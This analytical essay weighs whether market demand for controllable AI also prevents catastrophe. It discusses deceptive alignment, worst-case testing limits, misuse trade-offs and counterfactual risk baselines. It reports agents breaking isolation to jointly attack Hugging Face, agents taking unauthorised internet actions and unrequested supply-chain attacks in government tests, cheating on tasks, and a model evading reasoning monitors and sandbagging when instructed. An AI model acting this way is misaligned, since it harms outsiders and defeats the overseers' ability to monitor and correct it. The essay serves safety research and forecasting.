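The controllability that sells could also prevent catastrophe. What engineers learn from keeping a coding agent out of the wrong folder may also help keep a much more powerful agent out of a power station. But sales alone don't show this, because customers judge a system by the jobs they give it now.

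### Trust earned on small jobs

The best argument for the premise, from Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, is that organisations come to trust a system step by step, so any system that reaches important decisions will already have a record of sensible behaviour on less important ones.

Self-driving cars developed in roughly this way. Each improvement let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data for the next improvement. The process took more than two decades because safety limited how far each round could go beyond the last. Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar gap between capability and reliability in agents that book travel or answer customers' complaints, where mistakes are less serious but still matter.

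The AI Futures Project team, which wrote *AI 2027*, doubts in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that people are so cautious. They think the boldest users set the pace of adoption, not the most careful institutions. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any hospital deciding that they should. They also note that after Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler", its owner took it down briefly, and millions of people then went back to asking it factual questions.

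A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still makes the decision, so these examples don't show that people hand over control too early. But the Grok case shows that people may lose very little trust in a system after it fails spectacularly at a minor task.

A more serious gap is that the argument covers only deployed systems. Companies train and test their most capable systems before any customer relies on them, and a system can do harm at that stage too.

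### A system that behaves well until it matters

A system might also behave well on small jobs because it is being tested, then behave differently once it has enough power. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models already show some deceptive behaviour, but consider it "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". Developers already test for deception, and they can examine a model's internal workings, which gives them an advantage over the model. Better AI also improves the tools for detecting it.

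Engineers will have to solve deception, but unlike most engineering problems, it undermines the step-by-step argument itself. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a new system is sound, a 30% chance that it is clumsy and fails one small job in a hundred, and a 10% chance that it is deceptive and never fails a small job. If the system then completes 500 small jobs without a failure, the chance that it is clumsy falls to about 0.3%, which is the benefit Narayanan and Kapoor describe. But the chance that it is deceptive rises to about 14%, because a deceptive system was certain to pass. More small jobs won't lower that chance. It can only be lowered by a test on which sound and deceptive systems behave differently.

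In an online discussion of the commercial argument, one critic predicted that the market would drive companies to make systems *appear* to do what users want. He expected them to spend heavily on preventing another embarrassment like Bing's threatening chatbot, but not on research into deception. He also worried that the methods that prevent embarrassments would give everyone the impression that the problem was under control, then stop working on more powerful systems.

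Customers pay for more than appearances when they can check the results. A business, for example, will eventually find out whether its accounts add up. The objection applies to behaviour that customers can't check, or that a system would show only in circumstances that haven't arisen yet. One reply is that governments and the public would insist on better tests than customers do. That may be right, but the pressure would then come from politics rather than sales.

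Narayanan and Kapoor argue instead that the main defences should lie outside the model. They borrow most of these from older kinds of engineering. A system should have access only to what its task requires, stop automatically when it crosses a safety limit, and make changes that people can reverse. Other software should monitor it. Banks, hospitals and power companies should also strengthen their own security, which would protect them from both criminals and misaligned systems. These measures don't require anyone to know the system's actual goals.

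These defences also have to survive competition. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that if a person must approve every action, either she starts approving them without checking, or the product loses to a less safe one that skips this step. They expect less burdensome kinds of oversight to do better. So the market may well supply control, but it will tend to favour kinds that don't slow the product down.

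The AI Futures Project agrees that outside defences are valuable while AI is near human level, because they give people time to find something better. It doubts that these defences would hold against a system far more capable than their builders. A good password and a spam filter will stop an ordinary criminal but not a determined intelligence service. Intelligence services don't rely on computer security alone, and also check carefully whether their own employees are working for the enemy.

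The analogy is fair if such systems arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt they will, because they don't think AI will become meaningfully more capable than people using AI. So the two groups disagree about outside defences mainly because they expect different kinds of AI.

### What a clean test record can prove

Even without deception, a good average is weak evidence about the worst outcome. Suppose an agent earns its owner $10 on each task, but one task in a million causes $100 million of damage. Each task then does $100 of damage on average, ten times what it earns. But a customer who tries the agent on 10,000 tasks has a 99% chance of seeing no accidents and a profit of $100,000, and would then buy it.

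Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, distinguishes two ways in which safety research differs from ordinary AI research. Safety research has to show that a system won't do something, even under pressure, rather than that it can. It also has to establish a limit on how bad the worst outcomes can be, rather than report average performance. A study can meet one of these requirements and fail the other. For example, researchers who attack a model in a thousand ways are right to look for failures, but if they report only the average success rate, they may hide the one attack that would have caused a disaster.

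A short calculation shows how far testing alone can go. If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

p ≈ 3 / n

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate that testing can't rule out |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 330 |
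| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 330,000 |
| 3,000,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |

The last row is roughly the standard for commercial aircraft, whose designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Manufacturers can't fly a new aircraft for three billion hours before it enters service, so they have to argue from the design, by showing how each part could fail and what would happen next. Navaie uses the aviation figure only as an analogy, because AI has no comparable accident statistics and no settled list of the ways it can fail. He takes from it the principle that the evidence for a safety claim should be stronger when the failure would be worse and harder to undo.

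The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, that assumption is false, and running more trials won't fix the problem. Researchers who focus on the worst case, as in Ngo's grid, therefore want to search deliberately for failures and understand their causes, as well as count them.

In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that four reported worst-case or adversarial results. Nine discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its central claim. Navaie coded the papers alone, and the sample is so small that the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%. Still, it would be odd to expect customers to demand evidence that alignment researchers seldom produce.

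Navaie sometimes describes the aim of safety research as ensuring that catastrophic failures *never* occur, which is too much to ask. He concedes that no finite set of tests could fully assure the safety of a general-purpose system, and he proposes only to make safety claims easier for outsiders to check. A forecaster doesn't need certainty either, but she does need to know whether the evidence for a system's safety is about its average behaviour or its worst.

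### Failures in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, is a good test of the claim that markets reward appearances. The new version flattered users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI later explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The update did well in OpenAI's usual tests, and people who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

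Customers' approval helped cause the failure, though their complaints later helped end it. The flattery was obvious enough that people mocked it publicly. If it had been milder, the same ratings might have kept it in the product much longer. The episode is weak evidence about whether controllability rises or falls with capability, because the trouble came from what OpenAI rewarded rather than from a large increase in what the model could do.

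The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is more relevant to catastrophe. It began during a test of how well OpenAI's agents could hack. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to learn how the test would score them. On July 20, four days after Hugging Face made the attack public, OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers.

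No customer had trusted these agents with anything, so the step-by-step argument didn't apply. The outside defences also failed, because the isolation didn't hold. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that this is a reason to build better isolation, and that the damage was far from catastrophic. But OpenAI had more money and expertise for building it than almost any of its customers will have.

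Weaker agents could hardly have carried out such an attack, so capability clearly increased the harm that a loss of control could do. One incident can't show whether capability also made a loss of control more likely.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an accident that month. It was comparing two simulated computer networks by running seven models on them, for a total of 122 runs. According to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action on the real internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the rest. Neither model was on sale in the configuration AISI tested.

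OpenAI points out that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet, and that AISI considers this a possible contributing cause. An agent that misunderstands an unstated limit is less worrying than one that ignores a stated limit. The situation is also ordinary, since customers routinely leave limits unstated.

### Does control improve as models do?

Answering that requires giving successive models the same test. AISI did this in its hacking tests, where it checked for cheating by looking for actions that broke the rules of a task. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. If AISI ran each model a similar number of times, differences this small could easily be chance. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1% of runs and Claude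 Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

These rates show no sign that cheating rises with capability or that it is going away. AISI reviews the records by hand and says that, to the best of its knowledge, its published capability results contain no undetected cheating. But AISI would believe the same thing if a model had hidden its cheating well.

The most useful comparison is between GPT-5.6 Sol and its more capable successor, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI calls Astra better aligned. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. OpenAI also found Astra much less likely to lose data, make unauthorised transactions or get around controls in realistic workplace tests. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open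 Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI as reporting that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did.

In simulated tests, by contrast, AISI found that Astra attacked outside software suppliers without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Nobody had asked for the attacks, and the targets were outside the task. AISI had switched off OpenAI's protective filters for the test.

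| Test | Run by | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went beyond the authorised target | OpenAI | 48% | 0% |
| Flags for more serious misbehaviour on coding tasks | OpenAI | Baseline | About half |
| Completed an unrequested attack on a simulated outsider | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

These results don't necessarily contradict each other. To complete an attack, a model must both attempt it and have the skill to succeed. If both models had attempted attacks in 30% of runs, and Sol had succeeded in 21% of its attempts and Astra in 97%, they would have completed attacks in 6.3% and 29.1% of runs, almost exactly what AISI found. Astra would then stay within limits as reliably as Sol, but its failures would do more damage. OpenAI may also have trained Astra on situations that resembled its own tests more than AISI's. We can't tell from the published rates alone how much each explanation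 contributes.

Astra improved a great deal on the tests closest to what customers do with it but got worse on an independent test of harm to outsiders, which counts somewhat against the optimists' premise. But AISI designed its simulation to see whether such attacks would happen, so 29.2% is not an estimate of how often they would happen in ordinary use. AISI also switched off filters that are part of the product. If they work, the product is safer than the model alone, much as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

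Astra's rate of flags is half of Sol's, but if people give Astra three times as much work as they gave Sol, the number of serious lapses will still rise by 50%.

OpenAI also found that Astra is harder to monitor. The company reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and it says Astra has more control over that reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to do badly on purpose, it escaped detection, and when they asked it to carry out certain acts of sabotage, it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors. Because testers told Astra to misbehave, these results don't show that it would do so unprompted. OpenAI saw no evidence of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text.

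This is evidence that detection, at least by this method, will not keep up with deception as AI improves. It also makes the improvement in behaviour somewhat harder to trust. OpenAI calls alignment its primary means of preventing misbehaviour and monitoring an additional layer, while Narayanan and Kapoor propose the reverse order.

### When obedience is the danger

Better control over a model doesn't protect anyone from a user who wants to do harm, and may help that user. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI treats malicious use and unauthorised action by the model as separate problems, and says it must guard against both.

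*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that there is a tradeoff between the risks of misalignment and misuse. It considers an AGI powerful enough to dominate humanity. If the AGI is misaligned, it may seize power, because power is useful for almost any goal. If it is aligned, the people it obeys could use it to subjugate everyone else. Alignment research could therefore help a would-be dictator, who couldn't carry out a long plan with an AGI that wouldn't keep following his orders.

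They don't think the trade-off is inescapable. An AGI aligned with everybody's interests would leave no outsiders to exploit. A partly aligned system might pose no takeover risk without being perfectly obedient. A system could also be aligned with its makers' current goals and not adopt later changes to them. It would be harder to redirect towards a crime, but also harder to correct if the original goals were mistaken.

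Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think some influential alignment methods probably do increase misuse in practice. RLHF trains a model to be helpful and harmless, but a little further training can remove much of the harmlessness while leaving the helpfulness. Designers can also use the same methods to give a safe model harmful goals. Similarly, anyone who gains the authority to correct a corrigible system can turn it to a new purpose. Few customers want an assistant that resists their instructions, so the market mostly rewards the kind of alignment that makes misuse easier.

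Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, give censorship as a present-day example of the problem. China's internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare between 5,000 and 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Refusal training works the same way whether the forbidden subject is a bomb or a massacre. Ball and Hackemann consider alignment research necessary to prevent serious harm and don't want to stop it, but they want researchers to consider who else will use it.

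In 2024, the philosopher Yum went further than Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, concluding that aligning AI systems is likely to make the world less safe on balance. Kirk-Giannini, whose proposal for safer agents was Yum's main example, shares many of Yum's concerns but replies that the proposal's central claim was only that it lowers the chance of a catastrophe in which humans lose control. That claim can be true even if Yum is right about misuse, so the reply doesn't settle whether alignment makes the world safer on balance.

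Narayanan and Kapoor offer a more practical objection. A model asked to write a persuasive email usually lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, so they expect refusals to be a weak defence however well companies train their models. Email filters, secure browsers and checks on people who order dangerous materials don't depend on refusals. If those defences are strong, a more obedient model adds less to the danger. This argument is persuasive for fraud, but much less so for an AGI that could overpower the institutions running the checks.

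There is also some evidence that companies can reduce both problems at once. OpenAI reports that Astra follows its limits and resists attempts to bypass its safeguards better than Sol does, and that it refuses fewer harmless requests. The company can also make the model more cautious with users it considers high-risk. These results come from OpenAI's own tests, which concern misuse by customers. The safeguards offer no protection against misuse by the company itself or by a government that controls it.

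Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung place more hope in measures that reduce the risks of both takeover and misuse, such as slowing a race between companies, requiring outside assessments before release, and making companies liable for harm. They admit that their conclusions about particular methods are speculative. The trade-off still matters to a forecast. Suppose better alignment would lower the chance of a takeover from 6% to 2% but raise the chance of catastrophic misuse from 1% to 4%. If the two outcomes don't overlap, the total risk falls from 7% to 6%. A forecaster who counted only takeovers would think alignment had reduced the risk by four percentage points instead of one.

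### What the two camps agreed on

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint essay in Asterisk with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought them together and wrote the first draft. The essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, shows that the two groups accept much of each other's case about the next few years.

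They agree that alignment is unsolved even for current systems, and that on the present path AI systems will remain misaligned, often in ways that tests miss. People should therefore treat every system as possibly misaligned and never give it enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is. They want control methods that work without a solution to alignment, and they oppose giving current systems independent control of things like data centres, nuclear weapons or government decisions. They agree that an AI system can do a task well on average and still behave far worse than any human in the worst case. None of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, an AI system still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris.

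So neither side thinks that a product good enough to sell is safe enough to trust with everything. That is a significant concession from Narayanan and Kapoor, whose optimism depends on people continuing to withhold that trust. They and their co-authors also want regular independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and laws that require companies to disclose their safety measures. Customers seem unlikely to demand any of these on their own.

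They disagree about "strong AGI", meaning systems that can learn, adapt, act independently and work together at least as well as the best humans. Until such systems exist, they all expect AI to remain mostly a tool that can't work alone for long. The Hugging Face attack, in which hundreds of agents worked together over about three days, fits that expectation poorly.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen think alignment will be essential because other controls will fail as systems become increasingly superhuman. At the time of the essay, their median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively. They expect companies to automate AI research first, after which progress would speed up sharply. Narayanan and Kapoor consider alignment helpful but put more weight on the other controls. They think a company could build strong AGI only through long experience of using AI in the real world,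 which would limit the pace of progress.

Asterisk also quotes Narayanan and Kapoor admitting that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems begin to improve themselves.

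## Choosing a counterfactual baseline for AI risk

To estimate how much risk safety work removes, a forecaster needs more than a judgment of how well commercial control will hold up against rare failures and hidden motives. She also has to estimate the risk in an imagined world with less safety work. Nobody can observe that world, so her answer depends heavily on how she describes it.

### Four baselines

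At least four descriptions are possible, and people often switch between them without saying so.

| Baseline | What happens in it | What a comparison with it can show |
|---|---|---|
| No controllability work | Nobody works on making AI systems follow instructions, stay within limits or stop | How much depends on control of every kind |
| Commercial default | Companies do only the safety work that their own interest calls for | What AI laws and non-commercial research add |
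| Present course | Companies, governments and independent researchers carry on as expected | What a new measure would add |
| Present course minus one programme | One grant, team or law is missing, and everyone else adjusts | What that programme adds |

The commercial default is hard to define because a company's interest depends on the law. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers requiring the leading AI companies to carry insurance, so that insurers would enforce minimum precautions against catastrophe. The insurers would act for profit, but only because a law had created demand for their insurance. It seems most sensible to include ordinary contract and liability law in the commercial default and exclude laws written for AI. Other choices are defensible if the forecaster states them.

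She should also say whose interest she means. The same paper argues that managers probably give too much weight to short-term revenue and too little to long-term safety. A default that assumes companies serve their owners' interests over twenty years will therefore include more safety work than one that assumes they pursue this year's sales.

In an invented example, the risk of catastrophe is 7% on the present course, 10% under the commercial default, and 30% if capability stays the same and all controllability work disappears. If independent research is the only thing the present course adds to the commercial default, that research lowers the risk by 3 percentage points. Someone who compares the present course with the 30% scenario will credit safety research with 23 points, although 20 of them come from work companies would have done for their own reasons.

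A donor can't use either number to decide whether to renew a single programme. If ending it would raise the risk from 7% to 7.2%, the programme gets a credit of 0.2 percentage points. Credits calculated this way needn't add up to 3 points. Suppose two teams test the same models, and either would catch a flaw that adds two points of risk. Losing one team makes no difference, so each gets a credit of zero, but losing both raises the risk by two points. If instead one team has to find the flaw and the other has to fix it, losing either raises the risk by two points, so their credits add up to four.

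### Would anyone build AI they couldn't control?

The 30% figure comes from a strange thought experiment that holds capability fixed. In it, companies have the same AI systems as they will on the present course, but without the work that makes those systems controllable. This leaves aside whether companies would have built the systems without that work. Letting capability respond means also working out what companies would build, sell and invest in if they had no way to control AI.

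The effect of brakes on road deaths depends on the baseline. If every car kept its present speed and route but had no brakes, an enormous number of people would die within a day. But hardly anyone would drive at motorway speed without brakes, so if nobody had ever invented them, there would be few cars, and road deaths might be lower than they are now.

Much the same may be true of AI. A company that couldn't make a language model follow instructions would have to sell a base model. It could find some buyers, as OpenAI did for GPT-3, but probably not enough to justify what companies now spend on computing power. Systems as capable as today's might arrive much later or not at all. So a world with the same capability but no controllability work may not be possible.

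The example changes a lot if controllability work can affect capability. Suppose that without any controllability work, there is only some chance that equally capable systems would appear during the period, and that there is no risk if they don't.

| Chance that equally capable systems appear anyway | Risk without controllability work | Credit to all controllability work |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 23 points |
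| 50% | 15% | 8 points |
| 20% | 6% | −1 point |

In the last row, controllability work makes the world slightly more dangerous because it makes dangerous systems worth building. The example exaggerates this effect, since weaker systems would also carry some risk, a government might build a poorly controlled weapon that no customer would buy, and some of the avoided risk would only be postponed until after the period ends. Still, a forecaster who quotes 23 points is assuming the top row, even if unintentionally.

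Holding capability fixed makes sense for a short period after a system is built. If a thief copied a company's best model and removed its safeguards, the capability would already exist. AISI did something similar, with permission and in a simulation, when it tested GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's filters switched off. A forecast to 2050 can't hold capability fixed, because companies will have time to change what they build.

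Capability also changes under the commercial default. Removing independent research would probably make some products worse and delay capability a little (the spillover k in the earlier algebra), while removing AI laws might speed it up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that fierce competition gives companies a reason to move people and AI systems from safety research to capability research. A baseline with faster capability progress may therefore contain less safety work than the forecaster first assumed.

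### What a baseline has to state

Six questions cover most of what can go wrong:

1. Who acts differently? Removing one foundation's grants leaves other donors in place. Removing everyone who worries about catastrophe also removes some employees of AI companies.
2. Which work stops? "Safety research" may or may not include instruction-following, reliability and the prevention of bias. A survey quoted in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* asked how much to prioritise it in two versions, only one of which gave biased AI as an example.
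3. When does the work stop, and when does the forecast end? A programme that ends today leaves its past results behind.
4. Who replaces the missing work, and how soon?
5. How far does the work bring capability forward?
6. Which outcome counts? Extinction, a takeover by AI and the death of a tenth of humanity are different events.

Assumptions about replacement and capability can easily change a programme's credit severalfold. Suppose a programme lowers the risk by 0.1 points for each year it runs. If nobody else would do the work, ten years of it earns a credit of one point. If a company would otherwise take up the work after two years, the credit is only 0.2 points. If the programme also makes dangerous systems arrive a month earlier, and a month of preparation is worth 0.1 points, the net credit falls to 0.1 points.

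### What published forecasts assume

Between 2019 and 2022, three researchers gave probabilities that look comparable. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gave his in an interview with AI Impacts, *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019). Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* (2022) described how the most straightforward way of building very powerful AI could end in a takeover. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) assessed an argument with six premises, each conditional on the earlier ones.

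| | Shah | Cotra | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | About 10% | Above 50% | About 5%, later above 10% |
| Outcome | Extinction caused by AI working against humans | AI takeover | Existential catastrophe from AI that seeks power |
| Deadline | None | None | 2070 |
| Safety work | Past work, plus what conscientious researchers do anyway | Everyday safety and basic steps against takeover | Whatever people actually do |
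| Capability | Probably grows gradually | Companies push ahead without pausing | Whatever people actually build |

It would be easy to read the table as a ranking from optimist to pessimist. But only Carlsmith was forecasting what would actually happen.

Cotra's essay assumes a "naive safety effort", in which companies work hard to make their models behave well in "day-to-day" situations but take only basic and obvious precautions against a takeover. In her story, a company called Magma trains a model called Alex, partly by rewarding results that people approve of. When testers catch Alex lying, they penalise the lie, retrain the model and test it again. Alex eventually passes every safety test Magma can devise, but it has learned to get as much reward as possible, which sometimes means deceiving people who won't notice.

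Cotra thinks that methods like Magma's would be enough to stop a model from deleting a customer's code or making prejudiced remarks. Companies must prevent such behavior before they can sell a model, so her assumption is close to the commercial default. She also assumes that companies don't pause before their models could defeat humanity, and that the training method keeps working as they scale it up.

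She made the assumptions about safety and racing "not because I believe they are true" but as a starting point for discussing countermeasures. Her figure of more than 50% is therefore conditional and can't serve as her overall forecast. For example, if there were a 40% chance that all three assumptions were true, and the risk were 60% in that case and 10% otherwise, the overall risk would be 30%.

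The meaning of "basic and obvious" also changes over time. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all planned to use AI more and more in their safety work. A precaution that went beyond a naive effort in 2022 may be routine now, so a forecaster who borrows the assumption has to update it.

Rohin Shah estimated a roughly 90% chance that AI would not cause human extinction by "adversarially optimizing against humans", even without further intervention from longtermists (people who give great weight to the far future). He called the figure extremely rough. *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* (Bergal, 2019) shortens this to a 90% chance that AI systems will be safe "without additional intervention". The shorter version seems to cover misuse and ordinary accidents as well, and to assume no additional intervention from anyone, not just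 longtermists.

Near the end of the interview, Shah described a world in which the AI safety field had vanished but its past work remained, as did conscientious AI researchers whom the field hadn't influenced. This baseline removes only the field's future work. It differs from a purely commercial baseline because conscientious researchers may do more than their employer's profit requires. Shah also expected self-interest to help somewhat, since extinction would be as bad for the companies as for everyone else.

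He said explicitly that he expected other researchers to take the safety community's place, noticing failures and fixing the underlying problem rather than patching it. This expectation depended on gradual progress. If AI went from below human level to vastly above it within a week, he would put the chance of doom at perhaps 70%, though he trusted that number even less than his 10% estimate. The 10% estimate doesn't measure the safety community's value, which would require a second estimate for a world in which the community keeps working.

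The estimate in Carlsmith's report already includes society's response to danger. He expects that early failures could lead to product recalls, new laws and better safety standards, and he counts continuing research on alignment as part of the response. He doubts that the response will always be enough. He notes that scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus on climate change in the 1980s, but the problem is still getting worse.

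Carlsmith's estimate already includes the benefit of safety work, so treating it as the risk "without safety work" and then subtracting that benefit counts it twice. He doesn't try to say which interventions would lower the risk. He calls his numbers lower bounds on the risk from power-seeking AI, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of his six premises are false. For example, somebody might release a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive.

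*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a reply to this argument, treats the premises as separate claims instead of making each conditional on the ones before. This is a reasonable way to ask whether each is true, but the resulting probabilities can't simply be multiplied to get the chance that all of them are. Suppose there is a 50% chance that alignment is very hard, and the chance that some systems will seek power is 80% if it is and 10% if it isn't. The chance that both are true is 50% × 80%, or 40%. The overall chance of power-seeking is 45%, and multiplying that by 50% would give only 22.5%.

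Expert surveys seldom state a baseline for safety work. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, experts had to make their own assumptions about it. *Big Picture AI Safety* asked for the probability of an existential catastrophe and, separately, how the safety community would have prevented one. The second question assumes the catastrophe, so readers can't subtract one answer from the other. The interviewer also warns that people understood the questions somewhat differently.

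The AI Futures Project has given probabilities of catastrophe under two policies. Its worked example, described in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), covers the period between AI that automates programming and AI that outperforms top experts. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, the chance falls to about 40%. Both figures are judgments rather than estimates from data. The difference of about 35 points reflects the whole policy, including any delay it causes, so it doesn't measure the effect of safety research alone.

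"Full speed" doesn't mean "no safety work", either. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which builds on the same example, assumes that 5% of the companies' effort goes to safety. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* assumes that moving all computing power into safety research would multiply its share by 20 but would speed up learning about safety only 2.74 times:

Speed of learning = 0.5 + 0.5 × √20 ≈ 2.74

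If the same formula held for a safety share of zero, half of the learning would continue without any dedicated safety research. Setting that fraction at half amounts to assuming how much capability work improves safety on its own, which is one of the main points in dispute.

### What human-feedback research changed

RLHF is a real case on which to try the six questions. Paul Christiano worked on it from 2017 to 2020, mostly at OpenAI, because he thought it would help with harder alignment problems later. After ChatGPT's success, some people in the safety community argued that this work had made AI more profitable and brought the danger closer. Christiano defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023).

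He argues that the work is beneficial because researchers need a working basic method before they can study how it fails. More ambitious proposals use many of the same ingredients, such as learning from human judgments that are expensive to collect. Before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training AI this way was impractical.

As for the downsides, he argued that RLHF had added little to companies' revenue so far, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also argued that companies became more certain to develop RLHF themselves as it became more valuable, and that holding it back would have led people to underestimate AI for a while, then invest faster once they saw what it could do. His "wild guess" was that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI a few days closer.

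One critic strongly disagreed, guessing that ChatGPT alone had the effect of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capability, mostly because of RLHF. He also said that no other company focused on capability had set up its own RLHF system before ChatGPT, apart from Anthropic, which many of the same people had joined. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3.

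Christiano and the critic partly agreed once they discussed total investment. The critic estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, which makes $10 billion a 2–5% increase. Christiano was happy to accept an increase of that size. They then gave several estimates of how much later powerful AI would have arrived without various factors.

| What is missing | Delay | Whose guess |
|---|---|---|
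| Christiano's own work, 2017–2020 | A few days | Christiano |
| 2–5% of AI investment in a single year | Less than a week | Christiano |
| The release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks | Christiano |
| ChatGPT, including its effect on competition | 8 to 16 weeks | The critic |

The estimates of a few days and 16 weeks differ in large part because their counterfactuals remove different things. For ChatGPT alone, the two estimates still differ by roughly a factor of five. The critic thought the extra money would go more directly towards AGI than most investment does, and he worried about a race between Google and Microsoft.

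None of the rows removes RLHF alone. The critic attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would make it responsible for at least four to eight weeks. But that assumes nobody would have replaced RLHF with something nearly as good, and the evidence on this is poor. Christiano compared a newer OpenAI model that used reinforcement learning with an older one that imitated highly rated answers and thought the difference was modest, but the models may have differed in other ways too.

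The critic pointed to Bing's chatbot, which reportedly used the next-best method and behaved too badly, in his view, to be commercially viable. Another participant thought Microsoft had simply trained it poorly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. The chatbot could also search the web, so users could plant text for it to find.

The term "RLHF" is also ambiguous. OpenAI trained its older model on answers that people rated highly, which some researchers would call RLHF. A baseline world without RLHF could therefore lack only the reinforcement-learning step, or it could lack human ratings altogether, and the second world would differ much more from ours.

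It is also unclear whom the baseline should remove. Christiano believed that John Schulman, whose team he credited with building ChatGPT, would have done the same work or something equally good without him. The critic replied that Schulman was himself motivated by safety and might have agreed not to do it. A baseline that removes only Christiano leaves Schulman to build ChatGPT, but one that removes everyone who worked on RLHF for safety reasons may remove Schulman too.

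Another commenter thought the defence was self-defeating, because the research made no difference if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by advancing capability if they wouldn't have. Christiano rightly answered, "Doing things sooner and in a different way matters." If companies would otherwise have developed RLHF a year later, the research deserves credit for giving alignment researchers an extra year with it, but also blame for giving product teams that extra year.

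The value of the extra year is less clear. Christiano conceded that the follow-up methods he cared about most needed models about 100 times larger than he had expected. People could perhaps have waited for companies to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime. He also thought the best argument for a negative impact was about safety-minded people helping to train large language models at all, rather than about RLHF.

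A few days is a plausible estimate of Christiano's personal effect, but it is much less convincing as an estimate of what would have changed if nobody had developed RLHF for safety reasons. That difference could be weeks or months, and the exchange doesn't contain enough evidence to decide.

All the estimates in the table are also amounts of time. The invented rate used earlier assumes that a month of preparation lowers risk by 0.1 points, so a four-week acceleration would raise it by about 0.1 points. RLHF would then have been good on balance if its benefits to alignment lowered risk by more than that.

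### Business as usual and carbon offsets

Climate researchers have had a similar dispute. One of their standard scenarios, RCP8.5, has very high emissions until 2100 and no policy to limit them. Researchers often called it "business as usual", which made it sound like a forecast. In 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that this label was misleading, partly because coal use would have to grow about fivefold by the end of the century. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied that RCP8.5 closely matched total emissions since 2005 and was still useful for planning up to mid-century.

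A scenario can be useful for studying severe warming but a poor baseline for judging policy. A government that credits climate policy with the whole difference between RCP8.5 and the present course claims to have prevented a coal boom that might never have happened. But it can't build a baseline by removing today's policies and keeping everything else, because earlier subsidies helped make solar panels cheap, and a "no policy" world with cheap solar power would still include their effects.

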